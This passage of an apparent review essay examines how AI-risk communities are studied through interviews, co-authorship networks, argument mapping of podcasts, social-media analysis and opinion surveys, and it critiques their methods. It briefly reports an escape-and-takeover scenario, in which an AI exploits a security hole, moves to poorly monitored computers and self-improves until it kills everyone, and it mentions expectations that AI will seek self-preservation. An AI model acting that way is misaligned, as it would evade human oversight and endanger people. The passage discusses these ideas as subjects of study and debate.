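The journalist Jasmine Sun goes to San Francisco's AI parties and conferences and calls her work an "anthropology of disruption". She also holds hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading companies, some of them friends and some strangers. In June 2026, Qureshi interviewed her for 80,000 Hours about what she had learned.

Sun asked researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all, whether libertarian, left-wing or uninterested in politics, said they had no idea. They expected many jobs to disappear within a few years. Field and colleagues also found that company researchers expect rapid change. The answers Sun received suggest that this expectation extends well beyond people who would call themselves effective altruists or rationalists.

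But the researchers Sun interviewed keep building AI. Some are optimistic about what it will do for humanity, others think nobody can stop it, and a few hope to earn enough to avoid joining a "permanent underclass" once machines do most of the work. Sun's interviews show that a person can accept much of the community's picture of the future and carry on with a normal job at an AI company. Ahmed and Gleiberman's work alone could give the impression that anyone who accepts the danger goes into safety, because it follows people whose beliefs about AI led them to change careers.

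Sun also met influential people who didn't mind if humans lost control. One told her he was less worried about humanity's fate than about the possibility that "the monkeys are still running the show", meaning people. She doesn't think this view is common inside the companies. The view resembles e/acc's statement that it has no particular loyalty to biological life, but Sun doesn't say whether the man was connected to e/acc.

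Sun thinks status influences people's career choices. She says "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and ambitious young people gain more admiration by founding something disruptive. Her examples are Mechanize, which wants to automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". If she is right, e/acc's mockery may have influenced people who never joined the movement. She adds that technical safety research suffers less from the stigma, partly because Geoffrey Hinton and other AI pioneers have endorsed it. The rush of applications to MATS also suggests that the stigma is weaker there.

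Her promise of anonymity probably made people franker than they would have been with a university researcher who recorded them and asked for consent. It also means nobody can check her quotations or tell how typical they are. She gives impressions rather than counts, and she knows some of her subjects socially.

### Three explanations of shared belief

So many people at AI companies and in the safety community expect AI to change the world soon that their agreement needs explaining. They may have believed it before they joined, been persuaded by friends and colleagues, or seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

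Self-selection alone could produce the gap that Field and colleagues found. Suppose 20 of 100 university researchers believe that an intelligence explosion is likely, and half of the believers and a tenth of the sceptics take jobs at AI companies. Believers now make up 56% of the researchers who moved to companies (10 of 18) and 12% of those who stayed at universities (10 of 82), although nobody has changed their mind.

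Some people are clearly persuaded, too, since Gleiberman quotes people who came to help the poor and later decided that AI mattered more. Universities can apply the same sort of pressure in the other direction. If a student keeps quiet about superintelligence because her supervisor would laugh, her silence is no better evidence than an Anthropic employee's enthusiasm.

Company researchers may be better informed than outsiders because they use stronger models sooner. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the companies remember the arguments against rapid progress from two and four years earlier, and "they just turned out to be false." Companies also control what information they release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that claims about AI's benefits were held to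 a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Outsiders may therefore be missing evidence that they have no way to inspect.

To measure self-selection, researchers would need to ask people what they believe before they join a company or fellowship and keep asking for several years, including after they leave. If people mostly arrive convinced, their answers should hardly change. The MATS fellowship could also survey applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed. If only the fellows became more worried about AI, something about the fellowship probably changed their minds, though the surveys wouldn't show whether it was the friends they made or the experiments they ran.

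Differences in access to models could help separate those two causes. According to Transformer, access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Employees with access to unreleased models should be more convinced than colleagues without it who go to the same parties if inside information explains their beliefs, but about equally convinced if friends matter more. Chinese companies offer another comparison, because their engineers work with advanced models but live far from Berkeley's group houses. Participants who knew Chinese researchers described widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. This counts slightly against the inside-information explanation, but Field and colleagues had too few international participants for it to be reliable.

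The most direct test is to write down predictions and see who is right. In 2025, company researchers were more confident than academics that AI would soon take over much of AI research. A year later, Dario Amodei gave AI's growing role in building its successors as a reason to slow down, which is some evidence that the company researchers were well informed. But Amodei runs one of those companies, and AI that does much of the research under human direction is not yet an intelligence explosion.

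## Text and network analysis: who talks to whom, and about what

Researchers can study far more papers, podcasts and posts than the few dozen people they could interview. This material was also made for colleagues or followers, whereas interviewees know that a researcher is listening. To analyze this material, a researcher has to choose a unit (an account, a post or a paper), label each one, for example as "safety" or "optimistic", and decide what connects two of them. On X (formerly Twitter), the connection may be a follow or a reply. Among scientists, it is usually a co-authored paper.

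Both network analysis and text analysis lose information. A safety researcher may follow Guillaume Verdon because she enjoys arguing with him, but a count of follows would make her look like a fan. Language models now do much of the labelling of text, and they can miss jokes. *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)* (Brooks and Dupuis, 2025) used GPT-5 to compare posts from two social networks, and the model sometimes cited a sarcastic post as evidence for the opposite of what the writer meant. This is a serious weakness when studying a movement like e/acc, whose founders announced it half in jest.

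### The E-I index

The E-I index is a simple measure of how far groups keep to themselves. Count the external ties (E), which join people in different groups, and the internal ties (I), which join people in the same group. Then:

E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. If 80 of 100 ties are internal and 20 are external, the index is (20 − 80) / 100 = −0.6.

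A community with an index of −0.6 may not be divided, because a difference in group size can produce that figure by chance. Suppose 90% of the people in a network worry about AI, 10% are accelerationists, and everyone forms ties at random. The chance that a tie joins two worriers is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that it joins two accelerationists is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. So 82% of ties are internal and the index is −0.64, although nobody prefers their own side. If the two groups were the same size, chance would make half of the ties internal and the index would be 0, so −0.6 would be strong evidence of separation.

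Group size also affects the index when it is calculated for each side separately. In the same random network, nine in ten of an accelerationist's ties go to worriers, so the accelerationists' index is +0.8, while the worriers' is −0.8. An analyst who ignored group size could wrongly conclude that accelerationists are open-minded and worriers live in an echo chamber.

Pseudonyms can also change the index. Suppose a group has ten internal and ten external ties, for an index of 0. If one member opens three more accounts and all four of his accounts follow one another, the group gains six internal ties and the index falls to −0.23, even though nobody new has joined.

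To allow for group size, researchers can shuffle the labels at random many times, recalculate the index after each shuffle, and check whether the real network is more divided than the shuffled ones. Shuffling doesn't help with the extra accounts.

### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

The largest network study of these communities, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), examines the long-running dispute between people who fear losing control of AI and people who study its present harms. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias".

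These terms matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on papers the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety terms caught 91% of safety papers but also flagged 41% of the papers that didn't belong. The ethics terms caught 80% of ethics papers and wrongly flagged 56% of the others. Roytburg and Miller therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract, and it rejected nearly half of the remaining papers. Two people checked a sample of its decisions and mostly agreed with them.

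That left 6,442 papers. The researchers called a paper purely safety or purely ethics if all its matching terms came from one list. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 with terms from both lists. Even some of those 609 may not be evidence of contact between the fields, because "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list. A paper could count as mixed through that overlap alone.

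Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were within the same field. They report this as homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. Their figure corresponds to an E-I index of about −0.66, though they don't use that measure. Chance alone would put the index near 0, because the two fields are roughly equal in size.

The labelling method produces part of this gap. Authors were labelled according to their papers, so writing a paper together makes two people more likely to get the same label. For example, if an expert on hiring bias has only two papers in the collection, both written with a colleague about reward hacking, then both people count as safety authors and their tie counts as internal. Comparing the result with shuffled labels doesn't solve this, because shuffling also breaks the link between people's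 labels and the papers they wrote together. A fairer test would label each author in a pair using only the papers they wrote without the other.

Roytburg and Miller also don't explain clearly how they treat people who work in both fields. They classify 51% of the 4,564 authors as mixed, but the percentages they report for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if every author in the calculation belongs to one side or the other. The paper gives no rule for assigning the mixed authors, and because they make up about half of the total, a different rule might give a noticeably different result.

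Roytburg and Miller claim that a few people connect the two fields, but their result is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels. A few prolific people with many co-authors will lie on most routes between any two groups.

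They also call the connection extremely fragile, because the share of paths through the top 1% of authors fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected people. But the top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, so that removal would probably take out all of them. The share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

In the co-authorship network, 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to the safety field than to one another. At seven steps, the difference between pairs across the fields and pairs within them is too small to distinguish from chance.

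The study covers only conferences, so it misses work that safety researchers share only on their own forums. Safety researchers who avoid academic conferences may be the most insular. The study also can't detect ethics researchers who read safety papers closely but never write one.

Roytburg and Miller, of Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, paid for the project themselves. They want the two fields to merge, and they presented the work at a conference meant to bring the fields together.

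### Where optimists and pessimists part

It is also not always obvious what two people in different camps disagree about. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) draws on 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, on which researchers, executives and others talk for two or three hours. Truong and colleagues tried out their method on five guests, including Marc Andreessen, Guillaume Verdon and Eliezer Yudkowsky, before applying it to the rest.

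Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately summarised what each guest said about AI and broke the arguments into premises. A third, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and settled on one. All three agreed at least 75% of the time on every task, though models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes. The researchers sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and moral judgements. For example, "AI will make many jobs go away" is a forecast, and "automation widens the gap between rich and poor" is a causal claim.

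The first version, from December 2025, found 82 conclusions about existential risk, of which 26 were optimistic, 43 pessimistic and 13 neutral. The September 2026 revision found 209, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The revision lets one conclusion count towards up to three topics, which may explain part of the increase in the total. The optimistic share also rose, from 32% to 42%, so neither count is a reliable poll, even of podcast guests.

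In the December version, Truong and colleagues paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one. The models classified 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs as real disagreements, then searched each pair for the earliest premise on which the rest of the disagreement depended.

| Type of premise | Share of disagreements that began there | Share expected from how common the type was |
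|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Fact | 19% | 38% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Moral judgement | 1% | 15% |

The causal disputes were mostly about whether people design AI or it emerges from a process they don't fully understand. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses the extinction scenarios, said that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe, said that controlling a superintelligence is fundamentally impossible. The models classed this as a disagreement about facts, although both men were talking about machines nobody had built, so the borders between the five types are loose.

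In 59% of the 39 pairs of guests who disagreed about jobs, the disagreement began with a causal claim, usually about whether earlier waves of automation are a good guide to the current one.

The percentages in the table are less certain than they would be with 1,072 independent pairs, because the pairs come from only 69 arguments and each optimistic argument appears in up to 43 of them. One guest with an unusual way of arguing could therefore affect the results for dozens of pairs.

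Truong and colleagues conclude that neither debate involves much disagreement about moral values. That may be true of most guests, but their method would tend to miss such disagreement. Speakers left more than 90% of the moral premises unstated, and the models filled them in. For Yampolskiy, they supplied "Humanity being destroyed is bad". A model completing an accelerationist's argument might well supply the same ordinary value whether or not the speaker held it. The search also stopped at the earliest conflict, and people usually judge an outcome after describing how it will come about. The method could therefore miss the conflict over values between e/acc, which has no loyalty to biological life, and anyone who wants human beings to survive.

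The revision did find conflicts over values about friendship with machines. Eugenia Kuyda, who created the companion app Replika, said that 80% of its conversations make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute that in his episode. He prefers real human contact, so more data about users' moods would not settle their disagreement.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about what counts as a serious argument. Andreessen thinks the case for existential risk is untestable and self-contradictory. Yudkowsky answers with a sequence of steps in which an AI finds a security hole, moves to poorly monitored computers, and improves itself until it can kill everyone. In *Why They Disagree*, the models treated this as a testable scenario. Researchers can test some of the steps, such as whether a model finds security holes, but nobody could safely test the last one.

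Truong works at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, Puranam at the business school INSEAD and Koçak at Emory University. Their paper lists no funder. It covers people one interviewer chose to invite, 88% of them men, and probably reflects each camp's leaders much better than its followers.

### Why the AI community stayed on X

Much of the daily argument takes place on X. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* describes how AI researchers use X to discuss new models, papers and job changes, and sometimes to announce them before any newspaper reports them. Jacob Coxon's resignation post there got more than 100 million views. The term "vibe coding", for letting an AI write software from loose instructions, comes from a 2025 post by the researcher Andrej Karpathy.

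Researchers had already formed this community on Twitter when Musk bought the site in 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so many of the people who then competed to build AI could already read one another's posts. Claude Fischer's idea of critical mass helps explain why they stayed, since a researcher who leaves alone loses her audience. Researchers at Chinese companies now post on X to reach readers abroad, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opened an account in July 2026.

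Live shows on the platform, such as TBPN, Stabledash and MTS Live, let the same people follow technology news together. Their audiences aren't always as large as those of cable television, but the AI insiders among them are valuable. OpenAI, which the community talks about constantly, bought TBPN for a rumoured sum in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

This audience is tiny compared with X as a whole, which had 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January 2026. Brooks and Dupuis tried to identify the most influential individuals who post about AI and found about 740 accounts, or one for every 169,000 of those users. If the wider AI community were a hundred times larger, it would still equal only 0.06% of X's daily mobile users. Coxon's thread reached far beyond that group, though its view count may include several views by the same person.

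### Five outlooks among 740 accounts

To find those accounts, Matt Brooks chose about 50 that he thought offered high-quality discussion of AI. He then looked at whom they followed and repeated the process, giving more weight to accounts that other influential accounts followed. He used a language model to review up to 1,000 posts from each account and check that AI was a main subject. He removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, which excluded prominent figures such as Sam Altman.

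He collected 400,000 posts, all from after 1 March 2023, and had AI summarise each person's views. From the summaries, he identified five groups:

- People who think advanced AI could be catastrophic but that good institutions and technical safeguards can make it safe.
- People with a high p(doom), who want an international ban on building superintelligence.
- People who want to reach artificial general intelligence quickly by using more computing power, and to solve safety problems along the way.
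- Supporters of open models, who fear that a few companies will control the technology.
- Sceptics, who doubt that language models will lead to general intelligence and worry more about present harms.

Effective accelerationism isn't one of the five groups. Its supporters would fit partly in the third and partly in the fourth, so they may not stand out as a separate camp. The method could also have missed them. If few of the original 50 accounts belonged to accelerationists or followed them, the search would have found few more. Someone could test this by repeating the search from 50 accelerationist accounts and counting how many of the same 740 people turned up.

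The groups are also based only on opinions, so people in the same group may never have spoken, and close friends may be in different groups.

Brooks and Dupuis separately compared 19 hand-picked essays and reports about AI's future. The writers disagreed about how fast AI will improve, whether humans would lose control suddenly or gradually, and whether AI would bring economic abundance or collapse. But they shared several recommendations, including more alignment research, better security at AI companies and stronger government oversight. The selection helped produce that agreement. It included Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and a defence of d/acc but not *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Andreessen, who would have rejected the call for oversight.

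### Bluesky and Truth Social

To find out what people outside this circle think, Dupuis compared Bluesky, which many left-wing users joined after leaving Twitter, with Truth Social, its rough equivalent on the right. Each had about two million daily users. The researchers gathered around 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social, then used GPT-5 to extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each platform.

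Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype or "slop", and often treated using it as a moral failing. They ridiculed fears about superintelligence. Truth Social users were more divided. Some also called AI hype, but others were interested in it and used it, and a few cited Yudkowsky in good faith. If this is accurate, the AI safety community may find listeners more easily on the populist right than among left-wing critics of AI companies.

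Brooks and Dupuis's graph showed 64% of Bluesky claims about AI as somewhat negative and 15% as very negative, with a larger share of very negative claims on Truth Social. Their text instead said that 64% of Bluesky claims were "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social. When a reader, Jonny Spicer, pointed out the discrepancy, Dupuis accepted the point and called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", but was much more confident that Bluesky had hardly any positive posts about AI.

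A sample of posts also gives the most weight to the people who post most often. Suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 50 post 20 times a day and the other 950 post once a month. The 50 write about 97% of the posts, and a researcher who samples posts at random will learn almost nothing about the rest of the members. Brooks reduced this problem on X by taking at most 1,000 posts from each account and sorting people instead of posts, but he had chosen those people because they were influential.

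Brooks worked on the project during a fellowship on AI and human reasoning at the Future of Life Foundation. The pair published their results on a forum for effective altruists, where Brooks also offered his services to organisations in the movement. They want advocates to emphasise concerns that the left and right share, so they had a reason to look for common ground.

Users of both platforms distrusted technology billionaires, whom they called "oligarchs", and feared that powerful people would use AI for surveillance. But the search for agreement, done with GPT-5, covered only 30 topics that were popular on both platforms, which accounted for 3,460 of the 20,000 posts, so it would have missed anything that mattered to users of only one platform.

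Using the same word does not make people allies. A Bluesky user who objects to Palantir, a company that sells surveillance and data software to governments, and a Truth Social user who fears an "AI control grid" might both sign a petition against surveillance but may still despise each other. The study compared what people wrote on the two networks without counting any ties between them. Better evidence of an alliance would be people from both sides organising events together, or donors on one side paying for the other side's campaigns.

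## Surveys and experiments: who shares these views and whether campaigns change them

Researchers who sample posts learn mostly about people who post a lot. Surveys can also reach people who never write about AI in public, as long as those people respond.

### Two views of AI among specialists

Severin Field, who later led the interviews on automating AI research, ran a written survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. Most of the 111 who took part were academics. Participants said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

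Beliefs about AI tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could switch off a misbehaving one, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

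These are tendencies, and they don't divide the respondents into two clear camps. Field treats two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25²). While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and often meets people who put it at 50% could consistently hold both views.

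Field also asked when humanity should build AGI. The options were "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon but not as fast as possible" and "as fast as possible". Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". Field writes that "36" of the industry respondents preferred rapid development. This must be a percentage, because his breakdown by occupation fits 57 academics (66.3%), 14 industry respondents (16.3%), eight safety researchers (9.3%) and seven others (8.1%). On that reading, the 36% are five people, and it is unclear whether all five wanted AGI as fast as possible. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how common the e/acc position is among engineers.

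The industry respondents in Field's survey don't sound like the rebels Beff Jezos described when he presented e/acc as a revolt by machine-learning engineers against AI's would-be gatekeepers. They thought people overstated catastrophic risk, but on average they rejected the claim that safety work wastes time, slightly more firmly than the safety researchers did. Both groups were small, so the difference between them means little.

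Field suggests that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. In the survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to say that others overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

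### Four short readings

A better test of his suggestion is to give people the arguments and see what happens. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, then asked about the nine statements again:

- an extract by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, on the fear that AI's goals will not match ours
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies
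- a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*
- a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which doesn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the baseline.

Respondents liked Russell's text best. Concern about catastrophe rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the texts had similar effects. Aschenbrenner's method of extending past trends into the future annoyed at least one reader, who replied that "anyone with a scientific brain" knows you can't do that.

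Field thinks the result may show that experts' worldviews resist new arguments, but he may just have had too few readers. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If answers in each group had a standard deviation of 1.2 on the five-point scale, as they did for several statements, two groups' averages would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Few people change their minds that much after five minutes of reading. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the test more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect. The experiment also didn't test what happens to a student who spends several evenings discussing such texts with new friends.

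### How the question changes the answer

Larger surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed them four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 1,580 researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024. About half gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

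In mid-2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

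Both results can be accurate. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about fake videos, because they already exist. She may also doubt that extinction would come in her lifetime. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the replies, since another 4% named alignment and control, a category that includes the fear that humans will lose control of AI.

Each survey produced a figure its organisers might have hoped for. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for focusing on existential risk and for asking for probabilities, which they say hide researchers' uncertainty. They present their own 3% figure as a "corrective" to the safety community and conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology. But that figure comes from a question about people's single greatest worry, so it can't show that they dismiss other worries.

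AI Impacts' own results show how much wording matters. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who reported the previous survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

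A high p(doom) doesn't necessarily mean support for a pause either. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future. Of those who answered in 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%.

Opinion may have shifted since then. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and the summer's hacking incidents, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop it. If this was the same poll,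 the higher figure also includes those who chose to stop. Even a random sample of 103 has a margin of error of nearly ten points. Almost half of Cybernews' respondents still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

Nobody knows how the researchers who ignored these surveys would have answered. In the London survey, 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire, and 4.3% gave answers that the team used. People who fear AI may be more likely to reply to a survey about its dangers. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of a field may also over-represent optimists, since people who are pessimistic about a field are less likely to enter it. AI Impacts' sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

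### The public thinks AI is moving too fast

Random samples make surveys of the general public more reliable. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how fast AI was advancing. According to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 63% said "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The other 16% weren't sure.

In a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, 71% said AI development is moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The difference from Pew's figure may not reflect a change in opinion. Excluding people who told Pew they weren't sure, 75% said "too quickly", so how a pollster handles uncertain people can move the result by eight points.

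In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. People who want such rules don't necessarily support PauseAI's much stronger demand that governments halt training of the most powerful models.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) shows how much support can fall when a proposed measure gets tougher. In May 2024 the researchers asked 825 American adults about AI systems that can feel and perceive, which most respondents thought did not yet exist. While 66% agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, only 31% agreed with a ban. Support was highest, at 85%, for the vaguest proposal, that developers should start introducing safeguards against potential harms. The question didn't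 specify which harms, so people with different fears could agree.

Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers the same questions and found them more cautious about government action. Among the researchers, 41% favoured immediate regulation and 40% opposed it, while 66% opposed a ban.

Questions about trust are harder to interpret. Pew found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Some of them may want strict rules but doubt the government will write them, while others may think officials would write bad ones. Gottfried and colleagues also found that Democrats were now more sceptical than Republicans, whereas the opposite was true in 2024, when a Democrat was president. The answers may reflect who is in power as much as what people think about AI. About six in ten also lacked confidence in American companies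 to develop and use AI responsibly, so distrust of regulators doesn't imply trust in the industry.

### Where experts and the public differ

In Pew's 2025 survey of the public and 1,013 AI experts, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But both groups wanted more regulation, as O'Donovan and colleagues note. When Pew asked the public in 2026 about AI's effect on "society", 16% expected it to be positive and 40% negative.

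The London survey suggests that researchers and the British public disagree mainly about AI's benefits. Both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with under 1% of researchers. If Americans are similar, the public finds e/acc's promise of cures and abundance hardest to believe, while safety advocates can start from harms that most people already recognise.

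Some in the industry think critics would change their minds if they used better AI. Axios cites Andrej Karpathy's complaint that many people judge AI by a single session with the free version of ChatGPT. Pew's results don't support the simplest version of this idea. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Within each age group, the heaviest users may still be the most optimistic.

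The timing of public concern also limits how much of it campaigners could have caused. In June 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the first two years. ChatGPT came out in that period, but PauseAI didn't hold its first protests until 2023, and paid video campaigns came later. Concern among adults under 30 has continued to rise, for several reasons that are hard to separate using polls. For example, the share who think AI will reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years.

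### How many people accept the labels

Pew asked about the speed of AI's progress without mentioning e/acc or any other movement. The 2% who think AI is advancing too slowly are probably the group closest to e/acc, but that figure is a poor estimate of the movement's support. Some of them may never have heard of e/acc, and a committed accelerationist who is pleased with recent progress might answer "about the right pace".

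A poll about the e/acc label would need to ask separately whether people have heard of e/acc, can say what it means and agree with it. It should also include an invented movement, because some people claim to recognise anything on a list. If one adult in a thousand accepts the e/acc label, a sample the size of Pew's would contain about five supporters. If 1% of respondents ticked boxes carelessly, they would add about 50 false ones. A survey of AI company employees would be more useful, because supporters should be easier to find among them.

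When communities survey themselves, the respondents accept the label but may not be typical. Men made up 69% of respondents to the effective altruists' 2024 survey, compared with 81% of the AI researchers in the London survey. Part of the gender imbalance in AI safety may therefore come from the field that supplies its recruits, though many effective altruists don't work on AI.

A community's most active members are the most likely to see its survey and finish it. Suppose a movement has 1,000 devoted members and 9,000 casual ones. If half of the devoted members and 5% of the casual ones respond, the devoted members will supply 53% of the answers despite being a tenth of the movement. A survey that recruits through LessWrong would likewise underrepresent people who read the forum but never log in. If the devoted members are younger, better educated or more likely to live near San Francisco,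 the results will also overstate how common those traits are.

Self-selection can affect the beliefs a survey finds even more than demographics do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending a discussion of AI risk at Harvard. Before the event, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The Harvard question added the condition that AI development continued unimpeded, which may explain part of the gap, but people who expect a catastrophe are also more likely to attend such a discussion.

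### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics of effective altruism think its preoccupation with speculative futures crowds out discussion of discrimination, privacy and labour rights.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim on individuals. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, they reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various dangers worried them. The researchers assigned the headlines at random, so any systematic difference between the groups should come from the headlines.

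In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read. Hoes and Gilardi published their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to search the data for a convenient result.

The experiments also had enough participants for their finding of no distraction to be informative. Even with 12 equal groups, each would have had 900 people, about 40 times as many as read each of Field's texts. If answers varied as much as in his survey, a difference of little more than 0.1 points on a five-point scale would be statistically significant, so the experiments could have detected effects that his would almost certainly have missed.

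People answering a questionnaire can evidently worry about two things at once. But ministers have limited time and foundations have limited budgets, so an institution might neglect biased software even if no individual does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted.

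*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional version of the claim into steps. In one form, the claim is that talk of extinction attracts hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. Critics must show that the hype increased, that the talk caused it, and that it reduced efforts against those harms. The second point is hard to show because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. Likewise, the increase in safety papers at AI conferences would support the critics only if safety research took money or people that would otherwise have gone to ethics.

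Real campaigns differ from these experiments because people hear from both sides. A viewer might see a safety group's video about rogue AI and a paid influencer's post about beating China on the same day. In experiments on urban growth and a hate group's right to hold a rally, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that the strength of competing arguments mattered more than how often people encountered them. If that is true of AI, the pro-industry campaign could outspend safety groups and still persuade fewer people.

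In a direct test, one group would get the message about China, another the warning about rogue AI, a third both and a fourth neither. Researchers should ask everyone the same questions a month later, since an effect that disappears within a week is little use to a campaign. They could also offer each person a chance to write to a legislator, which would test Robert Benford's idea that frightening messages persuade people without moving them to act.

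### When a committed minority can change a group

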